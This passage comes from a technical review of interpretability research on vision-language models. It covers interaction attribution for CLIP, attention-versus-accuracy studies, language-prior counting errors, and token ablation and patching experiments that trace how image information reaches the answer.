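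4. Split the integral in two, one for each encoder. This is possible because neither encoder has access to the other's input. The results, $J^a$ and $J^b$, are each encoder's average rate of change along a straight line from the uninformative input to the real one. Moeller and colleagues approximate them with 50 steps.
5. Multiply the pieces back together to get a score for each pair of numbers:

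$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki} J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j$$

6. Add up the scores of all the numbers that belong to the same patch and the same word. This leaves one score for each patch–word pair.

In effect, the method works out how each patch shifts the image's vector and how each word shifts the caption's vector. A patch and a word get a positive score if they shift the vectors in the same direction and a negative score if they shift them in opposite directions. Apart from a small numerical error, the scores add up to the expression in step 2, which is close to the match score if the black image and the empty caption match nothing. Adding up the scores for the word "refrigerator" gives a heat map for that word alone, and adding up each word's scores inside the refrigerator's box shows which words that region matched.

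Moeller and colleagues save computation by applying the method to vectors near the end of each encoder rather than to pixels. By then the encoder has mixed information between patches, so a pair's score does not strictly belong to the pixels at the patch's position. Because of step 4, the method also cannot be applied directly to models that write their answers, where question tokens attend to the image.

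### Testing the pair scores

Moeller and colleagues first tested the scores by deleting or inserting parts of one input while keeping the other fixed. For the original CLIP with the caption fixed, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 16.3, compared with 20.5 for random order and 20.3 for the best competing method. The area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, was 24.4, compared with 20.5 for random order. For words, the method and its closest competitor scored nearly the same.

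These tests rank single patches or single words, so they do not check whether the method paired them correctly. To test the pairing, Moeller and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a dataset with captions and object boxes. They selected an object's name in the caption and found the patch that scored highest with it. With the original CLIP, that patch lay inside the object's box in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for the best competing method. With a version of CLIP trained on LAION, another collection of web images, their method's figure fell to 63%. For that version, the average share of positive scores inside the box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards.

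CLIP also reacts to mismatches. In photographs with two different objects, the score between an object's name and its box was positive 97% of the time, while the score between its name and the other object's box was negative 66% of the time. When Moeller and colleagues replaced an object in the caption with a wrong one, the score between that word and the original object's box fell in 95 of 100 hand-made examples. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

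Unlike a single heat map, the pair scores show whether CLIP matched "table" in a caption with the table or with a white refrigerator that the caption also mentions. But the wrong captions changed which object was present, not where it stood. The right pairs could therefore score high even if the model gave nearly the same match score to "a table to the left of a refrigerator" and "a table to the right of a refrigerator".

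### InteractionLIME and FIxLIP

Other methods estimate pair scores without looking inside the model. *DIME* (2022) separates a model's output into contributions from single sources and interactions between sources, then draws a map for each. InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, introduced, hides random sets of patches and words and records CLIP's match score each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

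$$\varphi(z^a, z^b) = \sum_{i,j} z^a_i W_{ij} z^b_j + c$$

Here $z^a_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and $z^b_j$ does the same for word $j$. The fitted weight $W_{ij}$ is the score for the pair. This method nearly matched Moeller and colleagues' method on words, but on images it did little better than random order, and its highest-scoring patch lay in the right box in only 35% of cases. Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version for the comparison because the original code was not available, so the original might do better.

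InteractionLIME's formula has no terms for single patches or words, or for pairs within the image or within the caption. FIxLIP, the method in Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, includes all of them. For any set $M$ of visible parts, it approximates the match score as

$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

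and chooses the numbers that best fit CLIP's outputs on masked inputs. In the sampled masks, each part is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. The fitted pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions, relatives of Shapley values that give the user control over $p$. Raising $p$ to 0.7, for example, keeps most of the image and caption visible, so the masked inputs look more like normal ones.

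Even a small version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues save computation by encoding the masked images and masked captions separately and comparing every image with every caption, so a thousand of each gives a million match scores. For large inputs, they also score only pairs among the most important patches and tokens.

They tested the method on collages of up to four objects, with a caption naming each one. They measured the share of the total pair score that had the correct sign, which is positive for a word paired with its own object and negative otherwise. With four objects, FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the version, and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92. Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance. Methods without pair scores were unlikely to do well, because the test depends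 on matching words to objects.

FIxLIP did better than Moeller and colleagues' method on insertion and deletion tests. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because Moeller and colleagues' method leaves out the effects of single regions and words, and of pairs within the image or within the text. FIxLIP also benefits from fitting its scores to the model's outputs on masked inputs, which these tests measure.

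In one of their examples, CLIP matched a picture to a caption containing the word "doll", and the strongest pair was "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". Separate maps could have highlighted both without showing that the model had matched one piece of text with another.

But the results depend on how the user divides the text. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, applied FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP whose tokeniser splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into four fragments. Scoring the fragments separately gave a noisy result in which the general word "angiogram" also had a high weight. When a grammar parser joined the fragments into one unit, most of the weight went to the clot. On captions of over 30 words, the version with separate fragments sometimes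 fitted the model so poorly that its adjusted $R^2$, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, was below zero.

Grouping words makes the results easier to read but hides the effects of individual words in a group. If the parser joins "white" and "refrigerator", the scores cannot show whether "white" made any difference.

### Pairs of regions

The kitchen question depends on a relation between two regions, so the most relevant pair consists of two image regions. Pairs of words matter too. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, although the praise comes from the two words together.

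They also tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which generates text, on a picture it described as "A dog playing with a basketball." Pairs of patches showing the dog and the ball had positive interaction scores, while pairs showing different parts of the dog had negative ones. The negative scores may reflect redundancy, since one part of a dog is often enough to recognise it.

The positive scores show that the dog and the ball together raised the probability of the sentence by more than the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't justify Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. A model that writes "playing with" whenever it sees a dog and a ball could also produce positive scores, even if the dog were asleep on the other side of the room.

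### Same colour or left of

A simpler example shows why we cannot tell from the scores alone how a model reaches its answer. Suppose a photograph shows a white refrigerator (A) with a white table (B) to its right. One model outputs 1 if A and B are the same colour, and another outputs 1 if A is to the left of B. Both output 0 if either object is hidden.

Each model outputs 1 when both objects are visible and 0 when either or both are masked. For both models, A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of ½, and their interaction score is +1. The interaction score correctly shows that each model needs both objects to output 1, but not that one model compares colours and the other compares positions. A better estimate of the scores would not reveal this difference, because they are calculated from four outputs that are the same for both models.

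Higher-order scores, which cover three or more parts, do add something in other cases. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "are there three chairs?" only if it sees all three. The interaction score for two of the chairs is 0 if the third is hidden and 1 if it is visible. A three-way score captures this dependence:

$$v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(\emptyset)$$

For the three chairs it equals 1. But the colour and position models have only two parts, so they have no higher order to calculate.

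Dividing the refrigerator and the table into patches would not necessarily help. Suppose each model can recognise an object and tell its colour and position from any one of the object's patches. Both models then output 1 under exactly the same masks, so their scores are identical at every order. A full set of scores, one for every combination of parts, contains the same information as the model's outputs under every mask, because either can be calculated from the other. Real models would probably differ under some masks, for example if one needed to see more of the table's surface. That difference would show how much of an object the model needs to see, rather than which property it compares.

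Gradient-based scores also respond to small changes in colour, so they could differ between the two models. But someone could not tell from one map alone which property the model was comparing.

Scoring larger groups also takes far more computation. The 226 parts that form 25,425 pairs form about 1.9 million triples and 106 million groups of four. Inputs to generative models often have more parts, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues note that one image can take up over a thousand tokens. These models also process image and text together, so FIxLIP's shortcut of encoding the two separately does not work for them.

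SPEX avoids checking every combination by assuming that only a few matter. It chooses its masks so that an algorithm from error-correcting codes can identify those few, which makes it usable with about 1,000 parts. On a question about a text of 128 sentences, it picked out the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. It still takes thousands of model runs, although *ProxySPEX* (2025) is designed to reduce that number. Kang and colleagues also warn that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter.

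### Changing a property instead of hiding the object

Editing the photograph separates the colour and position models immediately:

| Photograph | Same-colour model | Left-of model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Either object masked | 0 | 0 |
| Table painted brown | 0 | 1 |
| Refrigerator and table swapped | 1 | 0 |

Masking, like ablation, removes all of an object's properties at once, while each of these edits changes only one.

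The interaction formula can still be useful if it compares white objects with brown ones instead of visible objects with hidden ones. The same-colour model outputs 1 when both objects are white, 0 when only one is white and 1 when both are brown, so its interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The left-of model outputs 1 in all four cases, so its score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Only the pair score detects the colour comparison, because each object's Shapley value in the same-colour model is now zero. Painting one object brown breaks the match if the other is white and restores it if the other is brown, so the two effects cancel.

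So pair scores can help to identify a comparison if the experimenter varies the right property. But the experimenter has to suspect colour before testing it, and two objects in a photograph can differ in many other ways, such as size, material and distance from the camera.

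## Finding the right region and still answering wrongly

In several experiments, models answered wrongly even though they attended strongly to the correct region, so a heat map does not always reveal a mistake. If a model answers "chair" to the kitchen question, although a table stands to the right of the white refrigerator, its heat map may still highlight the table rather than a chair on the other side of the room.

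### Attention in right and wrong answers

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied questions about text in photographs, using a dataset that marks the text containing each answer with a box. They measured attention from the position where the model begins its answer. To correct for attention sinks, they divided each value by the corresponding value for the prompt "Write a general description of the image." They then divided the total inside the box by the average total for boxes of the same size across the image. This ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

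Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each answer. For each layer, they divided the average attention per evidence token by the average per token over the whole input, and did the same for the rest of the image. Early layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was correct. In one example, the deep layers attended to the correct evidence, but the model still wrongly connected the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text.

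The pattern also holds in newer models. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R³Sieve*, tested the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an object as covered at a layer if it met three conditions:

- The tenth of the image with the most attention included at least half of the object's box.
- The box received at least twice the image's average attention for its size.
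- The image as a whole received at least 1% of the model's attention.

By this standard, the models covered every annotated object in 80–94% of the questions they got wrong. The standard is lenient because an object counts as covered if any one of 36 layers covers it. However, requiring a single layer to cover all the objects removed only one case per model. Under this stricter rule, the figure was 60–77% for spatial questions with boxes for both objects, though each model got only 13 to 15 of these questions wrong.

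Attention is sometimes related to accuracy. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that models attended more to the correct option when they chose it. Yet even among the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option, accuracy was well below the human level of over 80%. The paper concludes that attention to the right place is necessary but not sufficient. The results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but a correlation cannot establish that it is necessary. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's attention was scattered in about 22% of its correct answers. Most of these answered questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, so no single region contained the evidence.

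### Text too small to read

Liu and colleagues believe that the models often have the evidence but fail to use it. Zhang and colleagues explain nearly the same observation by proposing that the models attend to the right place but cannot make out the details there. If the vision encoder never captured the letters on a sign, the model cannot recover them by attending to the sign's tokens.

LLaVA-1.5 turns a photograph into 576 visual tokens, so text that fills less than 0.5% of the photograph covers an area of fewer than three tokens. The model correctly answered 39% of questions about text this small, compared with 51% for text that filled at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the marked box to the input raised accuracy to 70% for the smallest text but only to 57% for the largest. Some of the original mistakes also suggest poor perception rather than poor reasoning. For example, BLIP-2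 read "moma" as "ama" and described an egret as a "white" bird.

A crop around the correct box gives the model both more detail and the location. To avoid giving away the location, Zhang and colleagues also made crops from the model's own attention. These raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on V\*Bench from 42% to 62%, so the model's attention often contained enough information to find the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed on GQA, where the objects are mostly larger. The crops also did little for questions about relations and counting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to using a single crop, which cannot focus on several regions.

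Some errors remain even when the model sees the relevant objects in detail. Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B the whole photograph plus an enlarged view of every marked object, and it still answered 22 of the 191 questions wrongly. Part of the problem was the multiple-choice format. Changing the order of the options changed 16 of the answers, and combining the scores from all the orders corrected seven errors and introduced one. In those seven cases, the model already had the location and the detail, but the order of the options affected its choice.

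Cao and colleagues also checked how much the answers depended on the objects. They compared the effect of covering the object with a grey patch to that of covering an equally large area elsewhere, measuring the gap between the logit of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one. On 115 questions about an object's attributes, covering the object reduced this gap by 13.3 more than covering the other area. On the 15 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, the difference was 1.5, so the object still contributed to the correct answer, but far less than usual. An attention map would not reveal this difference, because attention to the object can be high in either case.

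### Highlighting the evidence

If a model attends to the evidence and ignores it, making the evidence more prominent might help. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method that works as follows:

1. Take about 100 questions with marked evidence and find the tenth of the model's layers whose attention best separates the evidence from the rest of the image.
2. For a new question, average the attention in those layers to get a score for each patch.
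3. Remove isolated spikes and blur the scores into a smooth map.
4. Darken the photograph wherever the score is low. Each pixel's brightness is multiplied by $\alpha + (1-\alpha)e$, where $e$ is its smoothed score and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so areas with a score of zero keep half their brightness.
5. Ask the question again with the altered photograph.

Across eight models and four datasets of questions about text in images, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.7 points. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Merely telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence made almost no difference.

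LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, is weak evidence that it had failed to use regions it had already found, because the highlights came from another model. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues used highlights from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, the Qwen and Gemma models, which did not need another model's highlights, also gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. A more serious problem is that the prompts for the highlighted images included an instruction to use only words from the picture, while the comparison prompts did not. This instruction may have raised the number of exact matches by making the models less likely to rephrase.

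Even if the highlights caused the whole gain, that would not prove that the model had already located the evidence properly. It may have attended to several misleading pieces of text along with the right one, in which case darkening the misleading text corrects a partial failure of localisation. Cao and colleagues found some support for this when they blurred the background and left the object's pixels unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the attribute questions rose from 87% to 94%, although the sample was small enough that chance could explain the gain. Blurring corrected hardly any further errors once the model also had enlarged views of the objects.

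Models seem to answer some questions wrongly because they fail to find the object. *MHSA* (2026) gives examples in which a model's attention was diffuse and its answer wrong, and concentrating the attention on the object corrected the answer. In *SEE* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to draw a box around the relevant object in V\*Bench photographs. It drew a reasonably accurate box for only 20 of the 41 questions it had answered wrongly, so by this measure about half of its errors could be failures to find the object.

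But a model may have located the right region even when it states the wrong box. In *ConFoThinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL with a zoom tool sometimes wrote coordinates for the wrong region while its middle layers attended more to the correct one. Raw attention can also understate what a model has located. Zhang and colleagues, who studied attention sinks, made crops from Qwen3-VL-8B's attention on questions that called for a second look. The crops contained the centre of the correct object 22% of the time when they used the raw map, and 90% of the time after they removed the sinks. The share of errors that count as localisation failures therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure localisation.

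### Five rings and the answer "four"

The language prior may also explain wrong answers. A model might find and recognise the right object, then give the usual answer without checking the details. This rarely shows in ordinary photographs, because the usual answer is usually correct.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a fifth leg to a puma and an extra row to a chessboard, among other changes. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by asking them to count. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from the familiar version. People who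 saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time.

One of the altered pictures shows an Audi logo with five rings instead of four. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the rings, its last-layer attention from the answer to the image covered all five, but it answered "4".

The heat map alone does not explain the mistake. The model might have tried to count the rings and missed one, or it might have recognised the Audi logo and recalled that it has four. Both would require attention to the rings, so both fit the map. The wider results favour recall, since most wrong answers were the familiar ones. Accuracy also fell from 17% to 13% when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture. When they removed the background or otherwise made the subject less recognisable, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to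 35%.

Vo and colleagues examined a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to find out whether the extra leg was lost before it reached the language model. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged animals from five-legged ones using only the model's internal vectors. It was 95% accurate with vectors from the vision encoder and 89% with vectors from the last layer of the language model. The model itself was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it almost always answered "four". Information that distinguished the pictures was therefore present throughout the network but hardly affected the answer.

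This does not prove that the model counted five legs and then gave a different answer. The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing. A trained classifier can also pick up information that the model cannot use.

The language prior explains only part of the model's errors. In a test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where there is no familiar number to recall, the classifier was 99% accurate but the model only 66%. This small model evidently has trouble counting even without a misleading prior.

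Models trained to point at objects did much better on the altered animals. Molmo-72B was right 49% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when it first wrote out coordinates for the legs. The model's own output determined when this happened, so the cases may not be comparable. Still, the result suggests that covering the legs as a group is different from picking out each one, which counting requires. Asking the five main models to locate each leg before counting improved their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

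GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, did better than the five main models, scoring 31% overall and 85% on altered chess positions.

### Seven kinds of question

These experiments mostly treat questions about images as a single group. Gupta and colleagues, whose paper supplied the refrigerator example, instead sorted them by the step they test. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 3,500 questions from GQA, 500 for each of seven operations, and used GQA's scene graphs to identify which objects mattered. For a relation, they used only the object at its end, which would be the table in the kitchen example.

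They then ablated the object's visual tokens at each of the model's 36 layers in turn and recorded the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. A large drop means the correct answer depended heavily on those tokens. They compared the drops for questions the model had answered correctly with those for questions it had answered wrongly, using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. It is positive if the average drop was larger for the questions answered correctly.

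| Operation | Accuracy | Average drop, right answers | Average drop, wrong answers | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4% | 0.98 | 0.49 | +0.75 |
| Follow a relation | 44.8% | 0.89 | 1.12 | −0.17 |
| Verify a property or relation | 86.4% | 1.13 | 1.00 | +0.12 |
| Query an attribute | 67.4% | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.15 |
| Check existence | 82.5% | 1.15 | 0.78 | +0.30 |
| Choose between alternatives | 89.4% | 0.31 | 0.28 | +0.08 |
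| Filter by an attribute | 90.0% | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The same importance score has different implications depending on the step. Suppose the drop for some object is 1.2. On a selection question, this suggests the answer is right, because it is above the average for right answers and more than twice the average for wrong ones. On a verification question, it is close to both averages, so it barely helps predict whether the answer is right. On a relation question, it is slightly more typical of a wrong answer, because it is closer to the average for wrong answers (1.12) than for right ones (0.89).

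Gupta and colleagues name four types of failure on this basis. They say the model fails on selection questions because it does not find or encode the object, and on relation questions because it relies on the object too much. On verification, query and existence questions, they argue that the model finds the object but fails to extract the answer from it. They attribute the model's answers on choosing and filtering questions mainly to language priors.

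Two other interventions were meant to show which part of the computation was responsible. Blocking direct attention from the answer position to the object affected wrong answers more than right ones on relation questions ($d = -0.32$), mainly in layers 28 to 35, but made no clear difference on selection questions. Removing a feedforward layer's output at the answer position affected wrong answers much more than right ones on selection questions ($d = -0.80$) and verification questions ($d = -0.71$), but affected right answers more on attribute questions ($d = +0.33$).

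### What the drops can establish

The table supports the general point better than it supports the four explanations. A $d$ of −0.17 is very small. If the drops follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen wrong answer to a relation question has a larger drop than a randomly chosen right one only about 55% of the time. For selection, the right answer has the larger drop about 70% of the time. Neither difference is large enough to diagnose a single answer. Gupta and colleagues also group the question types inconsistently, because they treat checking existence as showing no link even though it has a larger $d$ than relations do.

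Their measure of the drop may have produced the relation result. They track the log-probability of the correct answer even when the model gave another one, and the same fall in log-odds lowers a log-probability more when it starts low. Suppose that ablating an object always reduces the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. An answer that starts at 98% falls to 95%, a drop of 0.03 in log-probability, while one that starts at 27% falls to 12%, a drop of 0.81. Wrong answers could therefore show larger drops even if the model relied on the object equally in both cases. This cannot explain the selection result, which goes in the opposite direction.

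Tracking the correct answer's probability also undermines the claim that access to the object "actively harms performance" on relation questions. If the model says "chair" and ablating the table's tokens makes "table" less likely, those tokens were supporting the correct answer, and something else led the model to say "chair". To show that the table's tokens caused the error, the researchers would need to find that ablating them made "chair" less likely.

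The categories are also loose. Gupta and colleagues' example of a failed selection question asks whether a helmet and a seat differ in colour, but a model could locate both objects correctly and still compare their colours wrongly. The relation result depends on the type of question. On VSR, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a single spatial relation, the clearest differences between right and wrong answers came from feedforward layers at the object's own tokens, while blocking direct attention had little effect for most relations.

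Language priors are a plausible explanation for the low scores on choosing and filtering, but the test with blank images only partly supports it. Without a usable photograph, the model kept 51.1% of its original accuracy on choosing questions, or about 46% correct. Guessing would do roughly as well on a question with two options, such as whether a chain is black or yellow. With the photograph, the model scored 89%, so it must have used the image. For filtering, the same calculation gives about 60% without the photograph, compared with 90% with it. The model may have depended little on the object's tokens because it got the information from tokens outside the box, where the encoder can also place it.

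This possibility matters for comparisons between models. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found no significant link between correctness and any of the three interventions for selection or relation questions. The feedforward results for querying and checking existence did replicate. Gupta and colleagues note that the tokens of different objects are about four times as distinct in Qwen2.5-VL as in LLaVA, so ablating one object's tokens in LLaVA may remove little information unique to that object. If so, a low score for the refrigerator in LLaVA could mean that the model did not use the refrigerator, or that it got the same information from the surrounding tokens.

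## Where a region's information is held in the network and how it travels to the answer

Heat maps drawn from a model's hidden states rely on the assumption that a visual token holds information about its own patch. Experiments like Gupta and colleagues', which overwrite the tokens inside an object's box, rely on it too. The assumption may not be true, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Researchers have tested it by removing tokens and by restoring them, and the results seem to conflict.

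### Removing an object's tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs in which the object of interest filled only 2–4% of the image. They kept those where the model identified the object normally but failed when noise covered it. At the input to the language model, they then replaced either the visual tokens at the object's position, those with the highest integrated-gradients scores, or random ones with an average token computed from 50,000 other images.

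The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong in three tests: describing the image, saying whether the object was there, and answering questions such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 13 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Highest gradients | 10 | 21% | 3% | 7% |
| Highest gradients | 20 | 33% | 21% | 18% |
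| Object and adjacent tokens | 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Highest gradients | 100 | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Ablating the object's own tokens did about as much damage as ablating 20 tokens chosen by gradients. Choosing tokens by location was clearly better only when Neo and colleagues added the ring of tokens around the object. Ablating the resulting 33 tokens did as much damage as ablating about 100 chosen by gradients. Much of the information was therefore near the object but not strictly inside its outline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient method, because Neo and colleagues computed its scores on the yes-or-no question and reused them for the other two tests.

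Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, got a clearer result with objects of more varied sizes. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list everything in a photograph. Replacing an object's tokens, about 8% of the image, reduced the share of objects the model named correctly from 58% to 19%. Replacing the same number of tokens chosen by gradients reduced it to 44%, and replacing random tokens reduced it to 57%. The newer InternVL3.5-8B also depended mainly on the object's tokens.

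The tokens within an object seem largely redundant. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the inner tokens and left a border one token wide, LLaVA's accuracy fell by less than three points. A map made by testing one token at a time could therefore show none of them as important, even though the model needs them as a group. Shuffling all the visual tokens did not reduce LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects, but its accuracy at drawing boxes fell from 35% to 2%.

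Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) give a finer map in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They repeatedly removed random sets of visual tokens from LLaVA models and estimated each token's contribution from the results. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but many tokens on the object contributed little, and a few in the background contributed noticeably.

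These experiments mostly concern what an object is, and the result can be very different for where it is relative to something else. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of pairs of household objects, with one to the left or right of the other, in front of it or behind it. Replacing one object's tokens reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around that object from 85% to 20%, but reduced the model's accuracy on the spatial relation only from 96% to 95%.

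Liu and colleagues conclude that the model does not need an object's exact boundaries to judge a relation. But the model may still have used the object's position, since replacing the tokens left a blank area where the object stood. In line with this, relation accuracy fell more when they stopped all later tokens from attending to those positions at every layer than when they blocked equally many random positions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's relation accuracy hardly changed when they replaced tokens, but it started at 25%, which is chance with four options.

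### Restoring one token at a time

In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found contrary evidence by using activation patching inside the vision encoder. Starting with CLIP, they corrupted the image with noise, restored one token at one layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost match score came back. They then compared this effect with how much the token's patch overlapped the box around the object mentioned in the text.

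Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. In six larger models, the average correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. S and colleagues conclude that a token can strongly affect the output without being in the relevant region. If so, maps of important tokens would be a poor guide to where the evidence is.

The measure of overlap is a problem, though. For patch $P$ and box $B$, they use

$$\text{IoU}(P,B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

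which is the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together. A patch that lies completely inside a box the size of $n$ patches scores only $1/n$. One of their examples of a mismatch is a token that restored 72% of the score but had an overlap of 0.049. A patch entirely inside a box of about 20 patches would have the same overlap, so this token may have been on the object all along.

Within a single photograph, patches inside the box still score higher than patches outside it, so the correlation could be high. Across photographs, the score depends on object size as well as location. A patch inside a box of four patches scores 0.25, while one inside a box of 100 scores 0.01, although both lie entirely on the object. The share of the patch that falls inside the box would have been a better measure.

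Restoring one token at a time also makes it hard to detect information that the model can use only when several tokens are restored together. If the model needs four tokens to recognise the table, restoring any one of them may have almost no effect, as with the AND model described earlier. Removing one token at a time has a similar weakness. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) reports that this hardly changed a model's predicted probabilities, so its experiments also removed blocks of nine. Some tokens in S and colleagues' experiments did have large effects on their own, but if most effects are close to zero, noise can easily hide a relationship between effect and location.

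The results also depend on how S and colleagues damaged the image. For Qwen-2.5, the correlation was 0.091 with diffusion noise and 0.029 with blur. For LLaVA-NeXT, it was 0.042 with noise and −0.022 with blur. Both kinds of damage affect the whole photograph, so restoring a background token might raise the match score by recovering the scene rather than the object. A more informative test would change only the object, for example by turning a blue shirt red, and restore whole groups of tokens.

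The two sets of results also come from different places in the network. S and colleagues intervened during encoding, while Neo and colleagues replaced tokens after encoding. Earlier research had found that some background tokens in vision encoders, called "register tokens", have unusually large vectors and seem to store information about the whole image. When Neo and colleagues replaced these tokens in LLaVA-1.5, the model lost at most 5% of its correct identifications. The language model therefore makes little use of register tokens, but they could still matter during encoding.

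The removal experiments give good evidence that information about what an object is stays near the object when that information enters the language model. *Where To Look?* does not overturn this conclusion, but it is a reason to distrust maps that rank individual tokens.

### Blocking the routes layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues applied attention knockout to four LLaVA models to find out how this information reaches the answer. They used six types of GQA question, with about 920 examples of each, and analysed only those the model answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they blocked one route at a time in a window of nine layers and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer.

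Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image in roughly the first five layers reduced the probability by about 60% on average. Blocking them around layer 10 reduced it by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the others. Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches containing the objects in the question from the rest of the image. The rest of the image accounted for most of the early fall, and the relevant objects accounted for most of the later one.

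In the middle layers, the answer depended on the final position attending to the question. Blocking this attention reduced the answer's probability by up to 30% for questions that offered a choice between two attributes. Blocking the final position from attending directly to the image made little difference, except for a small effect on open questions about an object's attribute.

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the lower-case answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%. In later layers, the capitalised version replaced it. For the kitchen question, the model would first arrive at "table" and then change it to "Table".

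Zhang and colleagues interpret the early step as adding general information about the scene to the question, and the step around layer 10 as adding details of the relevant objects. Knockout shows which patches the question tokens depended on, but not whether the information they received was general or detailed. The rest of the image also usually contains more tokens than the relevant objects, which may explain part of the early fall.

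Neo and colleagues found a more direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On their 100 open questions about objects, they blocked the final token from attending to the object's tokens and those adjacent to them. The model kept 82% of its original performance when they did this in layers 15–24, and 67% when they did it in every layer. Kaduri et al. (2025), in *What's in the Image?*, also report that models take fine details directly from the image tokens in the corresponding region.

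### A direct route and a route through the question

Salazar and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by showing that one model can use both routes. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two images with different answers. During the run on one image, they replaced the question tokens' hidden states at every layer with those from the run on the other image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens the other, so the model's answer showed which tokens it relied on.

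| Task | Images | Answer followed image tokens | Answer followed question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Photographs | 97% | 3% |
| Relate two objects | Photographs | 9% | 91% |
| Give an object's position in the image | Photographs | 10% | 90% |
| Give an object's position in the image | Coloured shapes | 100% | 0% |

The route therefore depends on both the task and the picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that when a photograph contains several objects, the model may have to work out which one the question refers to before it can give a position. The prompt's wording also affects the route. When they listed the possible answers in the prompt, the model began to use the question route for naming objects, although its accuracy hardly changed.

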